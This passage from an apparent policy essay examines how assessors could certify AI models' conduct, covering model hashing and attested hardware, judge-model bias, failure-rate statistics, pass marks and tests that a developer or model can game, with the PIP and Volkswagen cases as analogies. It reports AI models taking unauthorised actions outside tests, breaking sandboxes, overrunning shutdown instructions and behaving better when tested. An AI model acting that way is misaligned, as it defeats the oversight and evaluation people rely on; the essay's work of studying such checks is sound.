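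OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one member's terms in more detail. By default, assessors get models that are public or ready for release. When a safety question requires it, OpenAI has also provided early snapshots, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the models' reasoning. It offers its assessors payment, which some decline, and the payment never depends on the result.

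The terms on publication are harder to reconcile with certification. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt that OpenAI released requires written approval before any publication and makes the contract's terms confidential. Another exempts non-commercial research results that come from publicly available versions. Several critical reports have appeared under these arrangements, so OpenAI does not seem to use its approval as a general veto. Still, a competitor reading a favourable report can't know whether an unfavourable one is waiting for approval.

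The Frontier Model Forum suggests in its advice on rerunning tests that the assessor may use a "near-identical" version of the model. That may be enough for checking whether a test was sound, but two nearly identical models can differ in the behaviour a certificate describes. For example, a developer could remove an inconvenient tendency to stop from the version it sells and change almost nothing else.

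### The implants of Poly Implant Prothèse

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, sold a product that differed from the one its certifier had approved. European law required a *notified body*, a certifier authorised by a member state, to approve PIP's quality system and the design of its implants. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. The approved design specified a medical silicone gel supplied by Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many implants with a cheaper gel of its own. About 300,000 women received implants containing PIP's gel, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010.

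TÜV Rheinland's auditors had visited PIP repeatedly, but they announced their visits. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived and deleted its purchase from the purchasing database. They did not falsify the records of the approved gel, Nusil. According to the Cour de cassation in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), those records showed no purchases of Nusil gel in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. The auditors checked the purchasing department during their visits from November 2004 onwards, so they could have noticed the discrepancy without finding any of the unapproved gel.

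The courts disagreed about whether they should have. *PIP case ECJ clarifies scope of notified body's responsibilities under MDD*, by the law firm CMS, reports that a German court found in 2013 that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duty of care, and that an appeal court agreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. Whether patients could claim damages depended on national law.

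In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence found TÜV Rheinland liable and confirmed a provisional award of €3,000 to each of 13,456 women (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in 2023. It reasoned that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP hid the gel only when it knew an audit was coming. It annulled the award because the appeal court had counted from 2001, before the fraud began, and sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, report two further French rulings in 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the facts.

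TÜV Rheinland has a reasonable defence. It notes in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of the fraud, and that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. It also argued in court that reconciling the gel with the implants was complicated, because PIP bought many materials, held stocks and made several products. It added that the implants' rupture rate had looked normal until late 2009. If that is right, monitoring complaints would not have exposed the substitution for seven years.

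A European recommendation, reproduced by Lexaris, first gave notified bodies guidelines for unannounced audits but created no new obligations. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then made these audits compulsory. The PIP case heavily influenced the regulation's drafting, according to Mezher (2017) in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. Notified bodies must now arrive unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of what they find. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material matches the quantity of finished products.

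The appeal court in Aix turned away 6,205 claimants because their documents did not show that they had the certified model of implant. A hospital harmed by an AI model could likewise be unable to show that it used the certified model, unless the developer labels each answer with the snapshot that produced it and the hospital keeps the record.

### Tying the certificate to the model in use

A developer can swap a model more easily than PIP could swap gel, and often has innocent reasons for doing so. It may store the weights at lower precision to save money, or send easy requests to a smaller model at busy times. It may loosen a filter or rewrite the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Each of these changes can affect how the product behaves, even though its name stays the same.

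In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's openly published Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released, and their buyers had no simple way to tell.

The simplest safeguard is a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one digit of the weights changes the hash completely. The assessor computes the hash of the weights it tested and prints it on the certificate, along with hashes of the system prompt, filters and other harness settings. The developer can allow this because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. The technique is decades old, and anyone can apply it to an open-weight model. With a closed model, a matching hash proves only that two files are identical, not that the company's servers are running either of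 them. Lowering the precision of the weights also breaks the match, even if the model behaves the same, so the developer should submit the exact version it intends to sell.

*Attested hardware* can show that the server loaded the certified file. A protected area of the chip hashes the program as it loads, and the program hashes the weights. The chip signs both hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. A customer's computer can then check the signature, compare the hashes with the certificate, and open an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. This proves that a genuine chip loaded the certified model and that the customer is connected to it. It doesn't show which model is running on other servers, where the developer may be sending other customers.

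Hardware attestation works at scale in at least one place. Since 2024 Apple has run part of its AI service on servers that must prove they are running published software before an iPhone will send them data. But Apple makes both the phones and the servers, while developers who sell through other companies' clouds control much less of the chain. The largest models also run across many chips at once, all of which need attesting. Brundage and colleagues place hardware attestation at their highest level. They cite a pilot in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas on Nvidia H100 chips, though only with small models that were not in commercial use. Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to defeat attestation. In 2025 researchers with such access to Intel server processors extracted the signing keys using equipment that cost under $1,000, and a developer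 with its own data centre has the same access to its chips.

*Test purchases* need no cooperation from the developer. The assessor opens ordinary accounts, pays with ordinary cards and sends the service the same requests that it sent the certified snapshot. Because answers vary from run to run, the assessor compares how often each answer appears. Suppose the certified snapshot answers "yes" to one question 60 per cent of the time and a substitute does so 50 per cent of the time. If the service uses only the substitute, asking the question 400 times will produce about 200 yeses instead of the expected 240. That gap is about four times the standard deviation of √(400 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 9.8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

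The method is much weaker when the developer substitutes the model only part of the time. If one request in ten goes to the substitute, the overall rate falls from 60 to 59 per cent. The gap is a tenth as large, so the assessor needs a hundred times as many requests, or 40,000, to be equally sure. The assessor would need fewer requests with questions on which the two models differ more, but can't choose such questions without knowing what the substitute is.

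Test purchases are nevertheless the most useful check available now. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of statistical signature in their level 2. A match shows that the service behaved like the certified snapshot on those questions, for those accounts, on that day. Test purchases would miss a variant that differs only when told to stop, so the assessor should include some of the shutdown tasks among them. The developer's terms of service must permit automated testing from undisclosed accounts. The developer may still identify the assessor's accounts and treat them differently, as Volkswagen did with cars undergoing emissions tests.

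Auditors can also compare computing use with output, much as inspectors can compare gel with implants. Suppose the certified model takes two processor-seconds to write 1,000 words, and the service writes 10 billion words a day. That requires 20 million processor-seconds a day, or about 231 processors running full time. If the records show only 120, a smaller model may be answering many of the requests, or the engineers may have found a faster way to run the certified one. The discrepancy is therefore a reason for an unannounced visit, but not for revoking the certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn that such computing accounts are technically hard to keep, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take them on trust.

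A scheme could start with hashes on the certificate and monthly test purchases, then later require attested hardware for models that control something dangerous. If a check finds a mismatch, the developer should have to explain it within days. Many mismatches will turn out to be ordinary updates, and the scheme would have to decide separately when a changed model needs a new certificate.

### Keeping secrets from rivals

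An assessor that has seen one developer's training methods may be working for a competitor a month later. Confidentiality agreements are the usual protection, but leaks are hard to trace. The assessor may also unintentionally reveal what it learned, for instance by asking the competitor why it doesn't use a certain technique.

Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, since they have to examine each other's books while they are still competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing two of their remedies. A *clean room* is an isolated physical or digital space where people can analyse sensitive material but not take it away. A *clean team* is a group that may see the material but takes no part in decisions where it would give somebody an advantage. An assessor could keep a separate clean team for each developer. Auditors can also divide the work so that the person who reads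 the training records never sees the weights.

The assessor also has secrets, above all its test tasks. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that stop the company from observing or influencing the auditor's work. In the H100 pilot, the developer put a model into the protected area, the assessor put in its questions, and neither could read what the other had supplied. If this worked for large commercial models, it would remove much of the tension over access, at least for tests that a computer can score.

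Before the assessment, the developer and the scheme's operator should agree on a fixed list of results that competitors will see: the verdict on each clause, the failure rates, the number of runs, the versions and hashes, and the assurance level. The assessor reports these results whatever they turn out to be. The developer may correct factual errors and ask for a trade secret to be removed, with a neutral person to settle disputes, but it should have no power to approve the verdict. The terms in OpenAI's contract excerpts would need to change on this point. A full report could go to the developer's board and to the scheme's operator, which needs it for back-checks.

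Some secrets will still leak through the results. If the failure rate drops sharply between two versions, a rival can infer that the developer has found a better training method, though not what the method is. Developers already reveal this much whenever they publish a benchmark score.

### The security cost of access

Giving more outsiders deep access increases the risk of theft and of tests going wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had gone beyond their intended limits at two testing partners, during tests of hacking skill with some safeguards deliberately lowered. The UK AI Security Institute had given the models internet access to make the test realistic, but had not told them exactly how they could use it. It counted 19 cases of models taking unauthorised actions outside the test, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by another developer's. At the security firm Irregular,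 somebody had misconfigured an environment that should have had no internet connection, and a model broke into a real website that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise.

The UK institute noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI six days later. OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing, covering isolation, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation.

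These incidents give developers a good reason to be careful about access, but could also give them an excuse to refuse it. A developer might reject a strict assessor for inadequate security, yet approve a lenient one with the same equipment. The accreditation body should therefore set the security requirements and inspect every assessor against them, so that a developer can't invent stricter ones for a particular assessor. The requirements should include a deadline for reporting incidents, probably 24 hours.

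Most tests of conduct can also run with less risk than tests of hacking skill. In the shutdown test, the model keeps its normal safeguards, moves invented files between simulated servers, and needs no internet connection. An assessor that has to examine weights can do so on the developer's premises instead of taking a copy. Developers should give versions without safeguards only to assessors that can't answer their question any other way, and only for as long as the test takes.

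## Measuring conformity and comparing developers

Once an assessor has the right model and enough access to it, measuring conformity takes five steps. The assessor draws test situations from the specification, runs the model in a stated harness, judges each response, estimates a failure rate, and applies a decision rule that turns the estimate into a pass or a fail. Every step involves choices that affect the result.

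### SpecEval and the developer's own judge

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out what they call the first systematic audit of AI models against their developers' published rules. They split three documents into 118 statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot that Google's DeepMind built in 2022.

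GPT-4.1 then wrote test prompts for each statement, based on a set of scenarios. For OpenAI's rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic", one scenario had a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. GPT-4.1 answered its own prompts, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for adherence, and used the ratings to decide what to try next. After three rounds the researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, spread across the ratings, and checked a small random sample by hand. They put the resulting 2,360 prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They then gave a judge model each response, along with the statement and some examples of good and bad answers, and it decided whether the response adhered. The fees came to less than $100.

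The main measure was *three-way consistency*, the agreement between a developer's document, its model and its own judge model. The reasoning is that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's rules when assessed by its own judge model. Anthropic scored 81.6 per cent, OpenAI 75.9 per cent and Google 64 per cent, which Ahmed and colleagues describe as a gap of nearly 20 per cent.

A low score on this test is informative because the developer can't blame a hostile judge, but a high score is much less informative. A model that takes "stop" to mean "stop after the current batch" will overrun, and will approve its own overruns when it acts as the judge, so its three-way consistency could be perfect. A shared specification requires every developer to follow the same reading of a clause, but using each developer's own model as the judge lets developers keep different readings. It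 also lets the developer under test decide how strict the judge is.

The three scores aren't comparable either, since each developer answered questions about a different document. Google's score is the hardest to interpret because the Sparrow rules were written for another chatbot years before the Gemini models that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

To test the judge's influence, the researchers also had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash grade everything, and the averages were close to the own-judge scores. But three judges can share a mistake. For example, OpenAI's document told models to prevent imminent harm while giving only generic advice and a disclaimer, and the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR. Most models except OpenAI's also did badly on an OpenAI rule that asks for brief refusals without preaching. That rule looks more like house style than safety,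 so a shared scheme should probably leave it to OpenAI's annex.

### Testing rivals on the same documents

A later study, *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), helps separate how well a model behaves from how hard the document is to follow. Rhodes and Singer tested models against both OpenAI's Model Spec and a newer version of Anthropic's constitution, and included models from Google and Meta, companies with no stake in either document. They tested each rule with four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a boundary case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. They fixed the prompts in advance, so every model received the same ones.

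Anthropic's document was easier than OpenAI's, even for models Anthropic hadn't trained. The Claude models scored 12 to 13 points higher on it, but OpenAI's GPT-4o also scored 12.3 points higher, and so did Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After subtracting the average difference for the unrelated models, Rhodes and Singer found that developers' advantages on their own documents ranged from −2.7 to +3.8 points, none distinguishable from zero. Some of the gap in SpecEval may therefore also have come from differences between the documents. A shared specification would remove this problem, which is a good argument for having one.

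The models' absolute results were less reassuring. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's own hard constraints in 58 of 160 tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of 88 tests on Anthropic's hard constraints and Claude Sonnet failed three of 87, but both broke OpenAI's hard constraints about 19 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but the newer GPT-5.5 closed only about half the gap between it and the Claude models on OpenAI's document.

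OpenAI's own tests gave more favourable results. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72 per cent of 596 prompts, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest scorer, was also the grader, although with 596 prompts its two-point lead could easily be chance. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up.

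The two sets of results are compatible because OpenAI used simple, everyday prompts, while a quarter of Rhodes and Singer's prompts were meant to apply pressure. GPT-4o's compliance score fell by 21 points between the direct requests and the pressured ones, but the Claude models' scores hardly changed. A developer whose model is polite but gives in easily under pressure would therefore prefer OpenAI's test.

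### What the test situations represent

A failure rate always refers to some set of situations. Suppose a model overruns in 0.5 per cent of runs when the stop instruction arrives as a message, and in 6 per cent when it arrives through a control file. The draft shutdown requirement uses each method equally often, so the model's rate is 3.25 per cent. If nine operators in ten send messages, the rate in use is

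0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.05 per cent.

Both figures are correct, but the first is far above the 1 per cent limit and the second is only slightly above it. The scheme should fix the weights before anyone tests a model, use the same weights for every developer, and publish the rate for each kind of situation. A developer whose customers rarely use control files will want weights that reflect its own business. Those weights are fair for the certificate that covers its own harness, but not for a comparison with rivals.

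The way an assessor finds its situations also affects the rate. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including itself, in which researchers actively looked for serious misbehaviour. Such a search is good for discovering failures, but the number found depends on how hard the researchers look. SpecEval's prompts also came from an adaptive search, so a score of 76 per cent doesn't mean that one ordinary conversation in four breaks the rules. An assessor needs a random sample of situations to estimate the rate, and a set found by searching to reveal failures the sample would miss. It should report the two sets of results separately and describe any serious failure from the search in full.

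Ideally the random batch would come from real conversations, but those are private, most never involve the clause being tested, and the most dangerous situations may not have happened yet. Assessors therefore invent many of their tasks and try to make them plausible. When Anthropic revised its simulated audits, it added specific names and places, made the opportunities for bad behaviour subtler, and placed them later in the conversation. Realism also makes a model less likely to recognise the test, but a realistic task can still be unusual.

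All the calculations below assume that the test situations resemble real use. If they don't, adding runs will only make the results more precise for unrepresentative situations.

### Comparing models in different harnesses

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing a harness to suit the claim being tested. To measure the most a model can do, an assessor should give it the best tools and budget that a capable user would have. To test safeguards, the assessor should build the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount, including a custom harness. To compare models, the assessor should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and run the models in one shared harness or a small set chosen beforehand.

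The playbook's examples show how much a test's token budget and scoring can affect its results. In a test of hacking skill, the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and performance improved by up to 59 per cent. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours.

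These examples concern what models can do, but a conduct certificate concerns what they tend to do. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the playbook does not resolve how to evaluate such tendencies. Some of its advice carries over, but a better harness can make conduct look worse. Suppose an agent has a one in 5,000 chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step. It will take at least one such action in about 1 per cent of 50-step tasks and nearly 10 per cent of 500-step tasks. A harness that keeps the agent working longer gives it more chances to misbehave, so competing developers' models need the same limit on steps as well as the same tasks.

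A shared harness doesn't remove every unfairness, as this illustration shows.

| | Overruns in the reference harness | Overruns in the developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Developer B | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Developer A's model can beat developer B's in a shared harness even when B's customers get the better-behaved product, perhaps because B's model has had little training with the shared harness's tools. For coding agents, OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as one possible shared harness. Rivals can inspect it, but they may suspect that OpenAI's models have had more training with it. It would be safer to run every model in several harnesses from different developers and publish all the results, along with each model's result in the harness its customers get.

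The tested system also includes its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. A certificate for one would not automatically cover the other.

The assessor also has to decide how to count refusals, since a model that declines to move the files can't overrun. Rhodes and Singer left refusals out and reported them separately, noting that a model can raise its score by refusing selectively, without meeting any obligation. The effect in their study was small. Counting every refusal as a violation would have lowered Claude Sonnet's score on OpenAI's document by 2.9 points and GPT-4o's by 1.3. For the shutdown test, the simplest approach would be to publish the refusal rate and give no verdict to a model that refuses more than a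 few per cent of the tasks.

### Whether judge models favour their relatives

Reading every log by hand would take a great many people if a specification has dozens of clauses and each clause is tested with 3,000 runs, so most assessors will use judge models. Developers will want to know whether a rival's judge model scores their models fairly.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each judge compared pairs of answers that it had not written. To measure favouritism, the researchers kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, because measuring how often a judge prefers its own family's answers confuses favouritism with quality. Qwen looked very biased by that measure mainly because its family's answers were good. With the answers fixed, every family got more support from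 its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5 per cent of the outcomes.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar tendency among models that ranked answers to medical questions. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, so assessors can't rely on anonymity to remove it.

By contrast, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. When Rhodes and Singer replaced their Anthropic judge with one from Google and then one from OpenAI, the Claude models' scores hardly moved relative to other models' scores. The results may differ because these two studies asked whether an answer broke a rule, while the two that found bias asked which answer was better, which leaves more room for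 taste. But Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work that found family preference with written rubrics too, so a scheme shouldn't rely on rules to prevent it.

Differences in strictness between judges are a bigger problem than favouritism in Rhodes and Singer's results. GPT-4o violated 35.0 per cent of the hard constraints according to the Anthropic judge, but 22.5 and 42.5 per cent according to the two replacements, which read the same responses. Barring a developer's models from judging its own products would give each developer a different panel, and some panels would be stricter. It would be better to use one panel for everyone, with a judge from each of several developers. Each of those developers would then have one judge that might favour it. A smaller developer with no judge on the panel would lack that possible advantage, so people should review a sample of its results with particular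 care.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even an impartial judge makes mistakes, and if people label some of the runs, the assessor can correct for them. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound runs it leaves alone. A standard formula, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to judge models, then estimates the true failure rate as

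(flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge flags 5 per cent of runs, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent, this gives

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87 ≈ 2.3 per cent.

The judge flagged 150 of 3,000 runs. About 62 of those were real failures and the other 88 were false alarms, and the judge missed about seven more failures. Without a correction for these errors, the model would appear to fail more than twice as often as it does.

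When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected estimate a lot. If the specificity is actually 96 per cent, the estimate falls from 2.3 to 1.2 per cent, and if it is 95 per cent, the estimate is zero. People have to read many runs to measure specificity that precisely. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the human-labelled set and the test. With 200 sound runs and 200 failures in the labelled set, the interval in this example runs from zero to about 5 per cent, which is too wide to be of use in enforcing a 1 per cent limit. The uncertainty is much greater with a poor judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator, which is near zero for a judge that does little better than guess.

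The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the labelled runs as on the runs under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* distinguishes between calibrating a judge once for all models and calibrating it separately for each. Which method the assessor uses can affect which models pass. Suppose two models both truly fail in 2.3 per cent of runs, but the judge's specificity is 97 per cent for the first and 98.5 per cent for the second, perhaps because the second writes clearer logs. The judge flags 5.0 per cent of the first model's runs and 3.5 per cent of the second's. If the assessor corrects both with the first model's figures, the estimates are 2.3 and 0.6 per cent, so the second model passes and the first fails even though their true failure rates are equal.

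When failures are rare, a simpler method is to have people read every flagged run, which in this example means 150 logs instead of 3,000. That removes the false alarms, so specificity no longer matters. The readers would confirm about 62 failures, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 90 per cent gives an estimated total of about 69, or 2.3 per cent of the runs. The assessor still has to know the judge's sensitivity for each model, which it could estimate by mixing logs with known failures into those the judge reviews.

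### How many runs a claim needs

A model with a true failure rate of *p* completes *n* independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate when no failures occur. If a model completes 300 runs without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, a product that receives a million stop instructions a day could tamper with 100 of them.

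Claude Haiku 4.5 committed no violations in 88 tests in Rhodes and Singer's study, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3.3 per cent if the tests were independent. But they covered only about 22 rules, with four prompts each. If a model tends to keep or break a rule whatever the prompt, the sample is effectively closer to 22 tests, and the upper limit rises to about 13 per cent.

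The draft shutdown test has the same weakness. If the runs were independent, finding no tampering in 3,000 of them would put the rate below 0.1 per cent, but the runs repeat only 50 tasks. In the extreme case where tampering depends entirely on the task, the result would show only that fewer than about 6 per cent of such tasks provoke it. Five hundred tasks with six runs each would take more work to write but would give the assessor much more information.

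Comparing two developers can take far more runs than certifying either. In November 2026 Anthropic reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the older Mythos 5 in 39 per cent, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A couple of dozen runs each would be enough to separate Mythos 5 from the other two. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an assessor would need about

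7.85 × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002² ≈ 120,000

runs of each model. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce this somewhat if they tend to fail on the same ones. Still, if these had been two rivals' models, the developer with 3.1 per cent could not honestly have advertised itself as the safer one on the evidence of an ordinary-sized test.

A model's misbehaviour rate on one test is also weak evidence of its rate on another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK institute's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11 to 35 per cent. The sandbox figure for the same model was 39 per cent. The two tests used different tasks and counted different things as misbehaviour, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

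### Who bears the risk of a borderline result

A decision rule determines what happens when the result is close to the limit. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to document its rule when it reports a pass or a fail, but doesn't prescribe which rule to use. The draft shutdown requirement permits overruns in 1 per cent of runs, or 30 in 3,000. The table compares that pass mark with a stricter and a more lenient one. It assumes that the runs are independent and that people have checked the judge's verdicts.

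| True overrun rate | Chance of passing if the mark is 20 | If it is 30 | If it is 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.8% | 24% | 90% | over 99% |
| 1.0% | 3% | 55% | 95% |
| 1.2% | under 1% | 18% | 73% |
| 1.5% | under 1% | 1% | 21% |

With a mark of 30, a model exactly at the limit passes about half the time. A mark of 20 protects buyers, because a model at or above the limit has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, but a compliant model that overruns in 0.8 per cent of runs will fail about three times in four. A mark of 39 protects developers, because a model at or below the limit has less than a 5 per cent chance of failing, but many models that overrun in 1.2 per cent of runs will also pass.

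For safety requirements, the developer should bear the risk because it can reduce it by improving the model or paying for a longer test. With 30,000 runs, a pass mark of 271 failures protects buyers as well as 20 in 3,000 does, and the model with a 0.8 per cent failure rate passes 98 per cent of the time. The developer would have to register the longer test before starting it, as with any other assessment.

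The stricter rule also removes an incentive to run shorter tests. Under a plain 1 per cent limit, a bad model is more likely to pass a short test than a long one. If the rule keeps the chance of a false pass below 5 per cent whatever the length of the test, a model tested on only 300 runs must have no overruns to pass. A scheme could then set a minimum number of runs and let developers pay for more.

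If a judge model decides verdicts without human review, the pass mark has to allow for the judge's errors as well as chance. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a test that does this by estimating the judge's error rates from a set of human-labelled responses before deciding whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold.

With a strict pass mark for each clause, a model that meets every clause can still easily fail at least one test. If its true failure rate on each of 20 clauses is half the permitted rate, it has a 92 per cent chance of passing any given test, but less than a one in five chance of passing all 20. This is another reason to give a separate verdict on each clause, since passing every test would depend mostly on luck unless the tests were much longer.

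A pass-or-fail certificate doesn't show how close the result was. Of two developers with true failure rates of 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, one could pass and the other fail, although it would take nearly 40,000 runs each to tell them apart. Publishing failure rates avoids this problem, but it encourages people to rank developers on differences as small as that between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent.

Rhodes and Singer's findings support published comparisons. Changing the judge moved one model's score by as much as 22 points on a 100-point scale but hardly changed the ranking, and they advise users to trust the ranking more than the scores, on which a pass mark depends entirely. But a ranking can't show whether even the best model is good enough. The only two models that changed places were just two points apart, and the gaps between leading developers are probably closer to that than to the wide gaps elsewhere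 in the study.

A scheme for competing developers should therefore give a pass-or-fail verdict for buyers who need one, and publish the failure rate with its confidence interval and the choice of judges. It should also forbid developers to advertise a lead smaller than the margin of error. Publishing the rates also gives developers a reason to keep improving. If buyers see only the certificate, a developer that passes comfortably at 0.5 per cent gains nothing by spending money to reach 0.2 per cent.

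## Models and developers that behave differently under test

An assessor can measure everything correctly and still mislead buyers if the model behaves better during the test than afterwards. The developer may have prepared the model for the test, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully, even if nobody at the company intended this. Fresh test tasks are a good defence against preparation by the developer, but a much weaker one against a model that can tell tests from real work.

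### How Volkswagen's software came to light

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the controls did much less. Regulators ran the test on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds, so Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software had to detect.

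The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and hoped to show that cars built for the stricter American limits did better. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on public roads. The two Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment and the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

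The engineers published their results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. When American regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed superiors and told a Californian official the truth, and Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. About 11 million cars worldwide had the test-detecting software.

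Within days of making the case public, the federal agency told manufacturers that it would also test cars under other normal driving conditions, without saying which. The European Union, which had been working on road tests since 2011, required them for new types of car from September 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because road measurements are less precise. Since 2020 the European Commission has also had the power to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

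### Known tests and secret ones

American law forbids *defeat devices*, parts of a car's design that weaken the emission controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet. A shared scheme for AI needs a similar rule that forbids developers to make their models, or the services around them, comply better under assessment than in ordinary use. The rule should cover both training a model to do this and swapping the product after the test.

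Most preparation will be less blatant. Published test tasks end up in training data, sometimes by accident, and engineers naturally release whichever version scores best on the tests they know. Some training for a test is also acceptable. A developer that teaches its model to stop when told to, in thousands of varied situations, is doing what the specification asks. Such training becomes a problem when the model learns the 50 test tasks and little else.

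An assessor can check whether a model behaves differently under test by measuring it under two sets of conditions, as engineers at West Virginia University did with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Suppose a model overruns in 0.4 per cent of runs on published tasks and in 2.5 per cent on tasks its developer has never seen. If the two sets are equally hard, the developer has probably trained for the published set, whether or not it meant to. The certificate should use the 2.5 per cent rate.

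Secret tasks don't stay secret for long. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can usually read the tasks as they arrive. If each assessment draws 50 tasks at random from a bank of 500, a developer whose models have gone through seven assessments will have seen about

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 per cent

of the bank. Assessors should therefore use each task once and then publish it, so that outsiders can judge whether it was fair.

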